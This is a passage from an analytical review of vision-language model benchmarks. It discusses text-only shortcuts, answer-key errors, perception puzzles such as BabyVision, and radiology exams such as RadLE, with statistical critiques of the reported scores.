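|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
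| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The correction lowers the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.47. Without the images, the models still kept between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy, even on MMMU-Pro, which had already been through a text-only filter. But the images raised every model's score on each of these benchmarks, by 17 to 40 points.

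Gemini 3 Pro had both the lowest scores without images and the highest with them. Its results contradict the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points when they were added. Even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence, because on four-option questions any model that scores below 50% with images could satisfy it by guessing when the images are removed.

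The with-image scores on MMMU-Pro also look low, at about 7 to 13 points below Vals AI's four-option scores for the same models. With Vals AI's scores instead, the corrected ratios would be between 0.31 and 0.44.

Subtracting the chance level does not remove every advantage of multiple choice, because a model can also rule out implausible options. *DatBench* (2026), an audit of 33 image benchmarks by the company DatologyAI, converted the multiple-choice questions in AI2D, a benchmark on school science diagrams, to require written answers. Average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%, far more than the loss of lucky guesses could explain.

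### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models only on questions that need the image. Evaluators first run every model on the whole benchmark without images and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, then remove any other questions that model answers correctly. Finally, they test all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

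The team applied the method to three models, without the optional step:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

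Lucky guesses alone would remove a large share of these questions. According to *DatBench*, the probability that at least one of *M* models correctly guesses the answer to a question with *N* options is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. For three models, this is 58% with four options and 49% with five. B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, so most of the removals could have happened even if the text had contained no clues.

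The scores on the remaining questions are also biased downwards. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score 0% after cleaning, however well it did before, because the filter removes every question it gets right. Real models do use images, but if the image doesn't change a model's answer to one of the remaining questions, that answer must be wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

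The paper reports that cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, finishing 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Those gaps are five and ten questions, too few to rank the two models. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative and should not be compared with the scores of models left out of the filtering.

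### An audit of MMStar

MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions, was designed to exclude questions that models could answer without the image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, checked how well this had worked by running three small models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano, with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models' average score was the same without the image as with it.

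The 303 ties do not mean that a fifth of MMStar can be answered from text. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of these questions, and all three were right without it on only 26. Some ties would also occur by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the image-removed results among the questions 999 times. The shuffles produced ties on an average of 17.0% of questions, or about 255. The real data had 3.2 points more, or about 48 questions, and no shuffle produced as many ties.

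The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where knowledge can most easily replace a picture. Coarse perception, the category about the general content of an image, showed no excess. This suggests that MMStar's filter removed most text shortcuts, at least for models like these. Stronger models have more knowledge and might be able to use other shortcuts. The result also depends on how often a model answers without an image. GPT-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the image-removed questions, and excluding that model raises the excess to 7.7 points.

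### Why training lets a model ignore images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. The penalty for falling short is called the loss. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), and the lowest for one that ignores it is H(A | Q). The difference between them is

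H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. The formula measures how little a model gains from reading the image when the text nearly gives away the answer.

Some X-ray questions ask whether a bone is broken. If a perfect reader could always tell from the image, and half of the answers are "yes", ignoring the image raises a model's average loss by one bit per question. If 95% are "yes", the increase is only 0.29 bits. A model that reads the image still does better in both cases. The theory therefore explains why the pressure to use images can be weak, but it does not prove that training will produce a model that ignores them.

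The second part of the explanation is that normal training examples always come with the right image, so training doesn't teach the model what to do when the image is missing or wrong. The researchers suppose that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question.

The experiments support the second part of the theory better than the first. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer when it had the right image and to decline when it had a blank or unrelated one. The share of blank or unrelated images for which it answered as if it had the right one fell from 45% to 6%. Training on right images alone raised that share to 96%. A method based on the theory's first part, which rewarded the model for telling right images from wrong ones, barely changed the share.

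The full recipe added a stage of training on matching questions to images. With this recipe, the mirage rate fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But refusals of good images rose, from 2.6% to 14.8% on average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model's accuracy on good images hardly changed, so it had learned when to decline but not how to read images better. The mirage rates are probably all too high, because human reviewers confirmed only about 60% of the answers that the automatic judge marked as mirages.

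Ahmed and colleagues also measured how much images helped five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in ten domains. The gain in accuracy ranged from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. The large gain on DocVQA makes sense, since a model can't guess the total on an invoice. The MedXpertQA-MM figure is probably far too low. The researchers limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which leaves little room to reason about a hard case, and the models in the Mirage study gained 17 to 40 points from the same benchmark's images.

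Their data also confirm the problem with B-Clean's rule. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image, but with five independent random guessers the share would have been 69.9%. The models fell below chance partly because they sometimes declined to answer. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, and at least one model answered correctly for 17.5% of those.

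### How audits find wrong answer keys

The most reliable way to measure label errors is to have people recheck a random sample of questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) used this method to estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, and reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

The highest score a model can reach depends on the kind of errors in the answer key as well as their number. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a text benchmark on British public health advice, reviewers checked 800 random questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid. Most of these had two equally good answers, but the key accepted only one. A model that answers every valid question correctly would choose the accepted answer about half the time on these, so it would lose about 2.75 points and score roughly 97%. If the key had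 been wrong on all the invalid questions, the ceiling would have been 94.5%.

Checking a random sample takes a lot of work, so many audits cover only questions where models disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. In a high school exam with 25 such questions, two of the keys were wrong. One question asked for three types of sampling in order, and the key had swapped the first two. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions, and people confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

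*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark on long documents, looked for errors among questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key. This approach finds errors quickly but cannot give an overall rate, and the paper states that the error rate for the whole benchmark remains unmeasured.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a key is wrong. On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), every readable answer from the three models was the same option, which was not the one in the key. But when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the roughly 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. Many of the 134 may therefore be mistakes the models share, and Degtiarev and colleagues did not have anyone check them.

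Image benchmarks can have more errors than text ones, because an annotator can misread a picture as well as a fact. Reviewers of *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark on images of fire and smoke, found errors in 12.9% of the 2,800 questions they checked. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, though the two sets are not identical. A wrong key lowers a model's score only when the model would otherwise have been right, so weaker models lose less. *DatBench* discarded 42% of a set of driving scenes, but that figure includes pictures too blurred for people to make out the object in question.

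### What MMGist discarded

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, filtered 18 image benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro, for both kinds of problem:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: answerable from the text | 9,465 | 40.7% |
| Removed: nearly all models answer correctly | 4,954 | 21.3% |
| Removed: wrong key, ambiguous or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 6.7% |
| Kept | 7,262 | 31.2% |

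For the first filter, five models answered each question eight times without the image. The researchers removed a question if the models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Luck matters much less here than in B-Clean, because one correct guess is not enough to remove a question. Even if each model guessed at random and repeated its own guess all eight times, chance would remove only about 10% of four-option questions.

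To find flawed questions, the team flagged 5,477 of the remaining questions for reasons such as every model failing or most models agreeing on an answer that differed from the key. Five models then assessed each flagged question twice, with access to one another's verdicts the second time, and experts reviewed those that at least three models judged flawed. The experts therefore never saw errors that the models had missed. Of the 695 questions in the original pool that no model answered correctly, 27.8% were flawed. The rest appear to be hard questions with valid keys.

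Average scores were 20.3 points lower on the filtered set than on the full pool. Text shortcuts explain only part of the drop, since removing questions that nearly every model gets right lowers scores even if those questions test image reading well. The ranking of the 27 models hardly changed.

In this audit, the five models averaged 51.2% on MMMU without images, and only 15.7% of its questions passed all three filters. Yuan and colleagues do not say how many of the rejected questions had wrong answer keys, and a measured error rate for MMMU or MMMU-Pro alone is hard to find. The closest evidence is anecdotal. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) corrected two faulty questions in a Japanese benchmark that was partly translated from MMMU.

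### How large the two effects are

Text shortcuts make a benchmark look easier than the visual task it is meant to test, and the Mirage figures give a rough estimate of the difference. Corrected for a 25% chance of guessing right among four options, they imply that the three models could answer between 26% and 33% of MMMU-Pro's questions from text alone without guessing. If a model also answered all of those correctly with the images, the share of the remaining questions it could answer without guessing is (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀), where a₀ and a₁ are its accuracies without and with the images.

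| Model | Answers known, all questions | Answers known, questions that needed the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 53.9% | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 36.5% | 20.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 65.7% | 9.0 points |

Text shortcuts therefore raised these scores by about 9 to 21 points, or by 6 to 12 if Vals AI's higher with-image scores are right. The effect shrinks as models improve, because shortcuts can add little to the score of a model that answers nearly every question correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6% in Vals AI's test, so shortcuts add only about 5 points to its result if it can answer about as many questions from text as the older models.

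Label errors make a benchmark look harder than it is. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, they lower the highest possible score by at most about 9 points, because Fable 5.1 has already come that close to 100%. At MMLU's error rate of about 6.5%, the ceiling would be 93.5% if all the faulty keys were plainly wrong, and about 97% if all the faulty questions had two good answers. Fable 5.1 would then be only 3 to 6 points below the ceiling. MMMU-Pro's real error rate could be higher or lower, and finding out would require rechecking a random sample of its questions.

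## Perception tests that need little expert knowledge

Puzzles that need almost no knowledge help to separate perception errors from gaps in knowledge. If a model fails a puzzle that an untrained person can solve by looking, the cause can't be a lack of expertise. The model could still have perceived the image correctly and reasoned badly about it, so a failure doesn't prove a perception error.

Researchers were already studying such failures in 2024. The subtitle of *Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes the problem as "failing to translate detailed visual features into words". BLINK, a benchmark from the same year, contains classic computer-vision problems, such as finding the same point in two photographs, and people score 95.7% on it.

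### BabyVision

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of 22 types. They took the types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and discarded images that required cultural knowledge or a lot of reading. Two experts checked each answer independently. About two thirds of the puzzles have no answer options, so guessing rarely works.

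Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model scored about half of that:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Find the identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
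| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Each task has only about 18 puzzles on average, so the scores for single tasks are imprecise. But the overall gap of 44 points between adults and the best model is far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison with children is weaker. Twenty children in each of four age groups, all from one school, tried 20 of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only four puzzles. It beat the three-year-olds, so they must have scored more than 20 points below the six-year-olds. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly.

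### A puzzle about three bins

One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each connected to a coloured bin by a winding line. The lines cross, and the task is to say which bin each object goes into. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow bin and the apple core's to the green bin.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview first described the cup's line as going left, down the outer edge of the tangle, along the bottom and up to the green bin. It then described the apple core's line as going left, down the second vertical line and into the blue bin. That left the yellow bin for the newspaper, which was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. The model's description is orderly and detailed, and a reader could not find the mistake without looking at the picture.

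Small errors add up quickly in a task like this. If a model stays on the right line at 90% of crossings, it gets through seven without a mistake only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A person who follows the line with a finger has little trouble.

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models turn a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a line. One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles using reinforcement learning, which mainly encourages longer written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on puzzles about following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%.

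Another experiment fits this explanation less well, because the models failed even though they didn't have to put the path into words. The researchers gave 280 of the puzzles to three models that generate images, which could draw the answer. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 6.7% on following lines and paths, and none of the three solved a single maze. These scores are not directly comparable with those for written answers, because the drawn path had to match the correct route exactly.

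### Newer scores and resized images

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly during 2026. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. It also reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.6% with code tools, less than 9 points below the adults. The puzzles have been public since January 2026, so training on similar ones may explain part of the gain.

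Progress was uneven across developers. Qwen reports a score of only 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for its predecessor. Yet Opus 4.6 lost only about 6 points when Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures of everyday things, so a model can recognise objects well and still be bad at following a line.

An experiment from November 2026 helps to separate perception from knowledge. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They resized each image according to how much fine detail it contained, so that the model received more vectors for detailed images than for plain ones. Resizing adds no information to an image, but it can keep the encoder from compressing several details into one vector. In another condition, the models could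 also zoom in on parts of the resized image.

The tests included ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles that researchers designed in 2025 to be impossible for the models of the time. WorldVQA, which tests whether models can name what they see, is described below. These are averages over the four models:

| Test | Original image | Resized image | Resized image and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 44.1% | 63.4% | 71.5% |
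| BLINK | 82.1% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| ZeroBench | 10.7% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| WorldVQA | 38.8% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 72.0% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

Resizing alone raised BabyVision scores by 15 to 24 points, depending on the model. Much of what looked like a missing visual ability was therefore a failure to extract detail from the original image. Scores hardly changed on the three tests that depend most on knowledge (WorldVQA, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM), which is consistent with their main difficulty being something other than extracting visual detail.

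Scores on ZeroBench hardly changed either, so lost detail is probably not its main difficulty. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 20.3% with resizing and zoom. A human score for ZeroBench is hard to find, so it is difficult to say how far the models are behind people.

Zhan and colleagues also found that a model can fail to use details its encoder has preserved. They showed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rows of 6 to 20 objects, each spanning the width of ten vectors. A simple classifier trained on the vectors always recovered the right number. The language model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there was less than one object per vector, 27% of the time when there was exactly one, and never when there was more than one. The classifier had an easier task, because it only had to choose among seven numbers it had seen in training, but it could not have succeeded if the encoder had lost the count.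 Similarly, Lau and colleagues found that models could copy a printed maths problem correctly and still fail to solve it from the image.

### Naming what is in the picture

A model could not name a bird it had never learned about, even if it perceived the image perfectly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released WorldVQA in February 2026 to test this kind of visual memory. The benchmark has 3,500 image-question pairs in nine categories, including nature, architecture, art, brands and sports. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

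According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28%. The models did relatively well on brands and sports, which are common on the web, and worse on nature and culture. Moonshot's researchers also found that models have more trouble recognising things that appear less often in real data.

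Reasoning helps little on such questions, since at most it can rule out some candidates. A model can work out an angle in a triangle from other angles, but to name a moth from the pattern on its wings, it must already have learned which name goes with that pattern.

The models were also badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of 95% or higher in more than 85% of cases, so its average confidence was at least 81% (0.85 × 95%), about 33 points above its accuracy. Its stated confidence would have given users little warning of its mistakes.

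Later scores suggest slower progress than on BabyVision. Kimi K3 scored 50.2% in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, about 4 points more than Kimi K2.5 scored in February. The gain is uncertain because Zhan and colleagues appear to have used a sample of 400 questions, which gives the score a standard error of about 2.5 points.

WorldVQA and BabyVision seem to measure different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 9 points on WorldVQA but lost to it by 20 on BabyVision.

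A wrong answer about a picture can also come from not knowing a fact about the thing it shows. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a way to tell these errors from failures to recognise the thing. They first ask the model whether the picture shows the correct thing, then ask the same about three wrong ones. The model counts as having recognised the thing only if it answers all four yes-or-no questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 6% of the time. If the model recognised the thing but answered the original question wrongly, they repeat that question with the thing's name included.

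In one example, a model placed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. This was an error of recognition, because when asked, the model identified the building in the picture as the Forbidden City. In another example, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its home as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia. If the model also failed when the question named the moth, it presumably lacked this fact, but if it succeeded, it had the fact and did not retrieve it from the picture.

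Vo and colleagues found errors both before and after recognition in all four small open models they tested. Their check is easier than WorldVQA because models only have to confirm a name, not produce one.

### Audio

The same distinction applies to sound, where a model may fail to detect a sound or lack the knowledge to interpret it. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) introduced a broad test of how well models understand audio. *OScaR* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that models need, uses the test and describes it as having 5,305 questions on speech, music and other sounds, covering 49 skills. Some questions require models to process long recordings, locate sounds in space or compare several clips.

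MMAU-Pro is closer to MMMU than to BabyVision because experts wrote its questions, and all are meant to require several steps of reasoning. A wrong answer about a piece of music could come from mishearing a note, not knowing the name of a chord or reasoning incorrectly, so a low overall score would not show that models have the same weakness with sound as with pictures. Showing that would require short questions that any listener could answer, such as which of two sounds came first.

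### What the puzzles say about professional work

Some researchers choose questions for such tests because models fail them. *WorldBench* (2026), for example, uses questions that leading models answered incorrectly. This is less of a concern with BabyVision, because Chen and colleagues chose its puzzle types from children's textbooks and vision tests and did not keep or discard images based on model errors. They did set out to study a suspected weakness, however, so models' low scores on BabyVision do not represent their vision in general.

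The sceptic could also argue that radiologists don't need to solve mazes to do their job. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% on BabyVision but 76.8% on the Japanese radiology board exam. The resizing experiment also supports this argument, since BabyVision scores rose by 27 points with resizing and zoom while scores on the medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM rose by one. If poor perception were limiting the models' scores on those questions, a method that improved perception should have raised them more.

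The reply is that reading a professional image takes the same skills as solving the puzzles. One example is a gel, a laboratory image that shows DNA fragments as dark bands in parallel lanes. To read it, a biologist follows each lane down from its label and compares the height of its bands with those in a reference lane. A model that drifts into the next lane makes the same kind of mistake that Gemini made with the bins, and knowing more biology would not prevent it. Radiologists similarly have to follow a thin tube across a chest X-ray, past ribs and wires. Experts also attributed at least 35% of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU to perception.

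The high exam scores are weaker evidence for the sceptic than they appear. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.3% on the Japanese exam without any images, so poor visual perception could lower its score there by only a few points. Models can also answer many MedXpertQA-MM questions from the text, which limits how much they can gain from perceiving the images more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images on the Japanese exam than Claude did (11 points against 6) and also did much better on BabyVision. One would expect this if the two tasks shared skills, but two models are far too few to establish that they do.

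The puzzles therefore show that missing expertise is not the only obstacle, but they don't measure how many professional errors come from poor vision. A more direct test would resize the scans in questions that models cannot answer from the text alone, and check whether scores rise as much as they did on BabyVision.

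## Expert tests written to be beyond current models

A model that does well on a radiology exam may get much of its score from the text of the questions. Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, rules this out by giving the model a scan and no information about the patient. Researchers wrote it and several other tests to be hard for the best models of the time. How they made the questions hard affects what a low first score means and how fast later scores are likely to rise.

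### Fifty scans without a patient history

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two certified radiologists then chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had to show a condition that both radiologists had encountered in the previous five years, and the image alone had to support a single definite diagnosis. Test-takers see one image, with no answer options, and name the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earns one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The team keeps the images private so that developers cannot train models on them.

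Four certified radiologists and four trainees took the test. In August 2025 the researchers also gave it three times to each of five models, using the models' public websites with reasoning switched on.

| Who answered | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
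| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

o3 scored 23% on this test, far below the 72% with images and 67% without them that it scored on the Japanese radiology board exam. The radiologists who took this test scored 83%, higher than the 72% that five newly certified radiologists averaged on the Japanese exam. The two groups were different people, and those who took this test may have had more experience, but the contrast suggests that losing the text and the answer options hurt the models more than the difficulty of the diseases did.

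With only 50 cases, a model that gets 15 right could plausibly have a true accuracy of anywhere from 19% to 44% on cases of this kind. The ranking of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 is therefore uncertain, but the gap between all three and the radiologists is far too large to be due to chance.

The trainees' overall score of 45% is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Datta and colleagues report that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no average of those scores can be below 53%. The average weighted by number of cases is 56%. The same calculation gives 87% for the radiologists, a little above the reported 83%, and matches the models' reported scores almost exactly. The trainees may therefore have been 26 points ahead of GPT-5 rather than 15.

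### How the models went wrong

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the mistakes into classes, which they adapted from earlier work on the errors of human radiologists. Their examples all come from GPT-5:

| Class | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Missing an abnormality | Overlooked a ballooning at the lower end of the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder |
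| Perception | Reporting an abnormality that is not there | In the same case, described many cysts in two normal kidneys |
| Perception | Putting an abnormality in the wrong place | Saw a parasitic cyst in the middle of the chest but failed to place it inside the heart |
| Interpretation | Misreading a finding | Saw that the collarbone was raised but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of damage to the joint at the collarbone's end |
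| Interpretation | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Named the wrong brain disease on the basis of one abnormal area |
| Communication | Contradicting its own findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

A model can make several of these errors on one scan. In the kidney case, the model missed the real abnormality and reported one that was not there, which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease.

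Datta and colleagues add four biases that can make such errors more likely. The model sometimes stuck to its first idea despite contrary evidence, or preferred common diagnoses, such as pneumonia when the X-ray showed a rare malformation of the blood vessels. In another case it focused on a harmless dark patch in the spleen and ignored a shrunken liver. The fourth bias came from the prompt's wording. GPT-5 correctly found two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis, so the mistake is partly due to a flaw in the test.

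The paper calls perception errors prevalent, especially missed abnormalities, but gives no count for any class of error. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, and Datta and colleagues describe the patterns as tendencies rather than established mechanisms. They also found that longer reasoning hardly helped, which fits the idea that perception was the main obstacle. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased the average time per case from 10 to 66 seconds, but the score only rose from 25% to 26%.

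### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

In November 2025 the team gave the same 50 cases to Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that the model scored 51% in a single run on Google's website. It averaged 57% over three more runs through the API with a high level of reasoning (59%, 52% and 60%).

The claim in the title may not hold, because it depends on the trainees' score. In the run on the website, Gemini 3 Pro scored three cases above the trainees' reported 45%. If the trainees actually scored about 56%, the model did worse than they did in that run and matched them in the other three.

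Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is much firmer. Through the API and at high effort, GPT-5 scored 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 57%. The test has only 50 cases, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 16–40% and 43–70%). In one example, a case of appendicitis, GPT-5 considered Crohn's disease and two ways the bowel could have folded into itself, then chose one of the folds. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described it as swollen, with fluid inside and inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five other conditions by name.

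### Points for knowing when to stop

By July 2026 the team had produced a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models on it. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, test-takers in RadLE 2.0 rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758.

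Confident wrong answers lose points, so a score of 988.7 out of 2,000 does not mean that the radiologists got half of the cases right. The maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases implies 10 points per case. Someone who answered every case with full confidence and got 75% right would earn 1,500 points for the 150 correct answers and lose 500 for the 50 wrong ones, for a total of 1,000.

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different scores. Suppose each gives the correct diagnosis in 100 of the 200 cases and always answers with full confidence when it answers at all:

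| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Model B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 1,000 − 200 = 800 |

Model B diagnoses no more scans correctly than model A, but when it names a disease it is right five times out of six. A hospital could use those answers and send the 80 scans without a diagnosis to a radiologist, whereas with model A it would have to check all 200.

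Under this rule, a fully confident answer is worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is low for medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer lost 30 points instead of 10, a model would need to be at least 75% sure before it answered, and model B's score would fall from 800 to 400. The ranking on RadLE 2.0 therefore depends partly on a judgement about how bad mistakes are.

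Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score, ten months after Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1% on the first version. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. Gemini 3 Pro, then about eight months old, had the highest raw accuracy, nearly equal to the radiologists'. Many of the open and specialised medical models attempted almost every case and were often wrong, frequently with medium or high confidence. The team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. Part of the remaining gap could therefore close without models getting better at reading scans.

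The near-tie in accuracy is puzzling. On the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 points behind the radiologists, and a newer model cannot explain why this gap almost disappeared. The new cases may suit models better, or the new panel of radiologists may have been weaker. Allowing "I don't know" could also have narrowed the gap, because a radiologist who declines a case gives up the chance of a lucky guess that a model would have by always answering.

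### Tests of clinical work

RadLE shows one chosen image, while a working radiologist opens a study in a viewer, looks through it, marks what is abnormal and files a report. *ABRA* (2026) tests models on tasks of this kind. In one condition the benchmark supplies the findings, so the model only has to operate the software correctly. In the other, the model has to find them in the images itself. BI-RADS, in the table, is the standard scale on which radiologists grade breast scans. The figures are scores for the outcome of the task, where 1 is the maximum:

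| Model | Annotation, findings supplied | Annotation, model reads images | BI-RADS, findings supplied | BI-RADS, model reads images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The software and the task stay the same, so most of the loss must come from reading the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do every annotation task when it was given the findings, but almost none when it had to identify them itself. This is strong evidence that using a radiology viewer was a minor obstacle for most of these models by May 2026.

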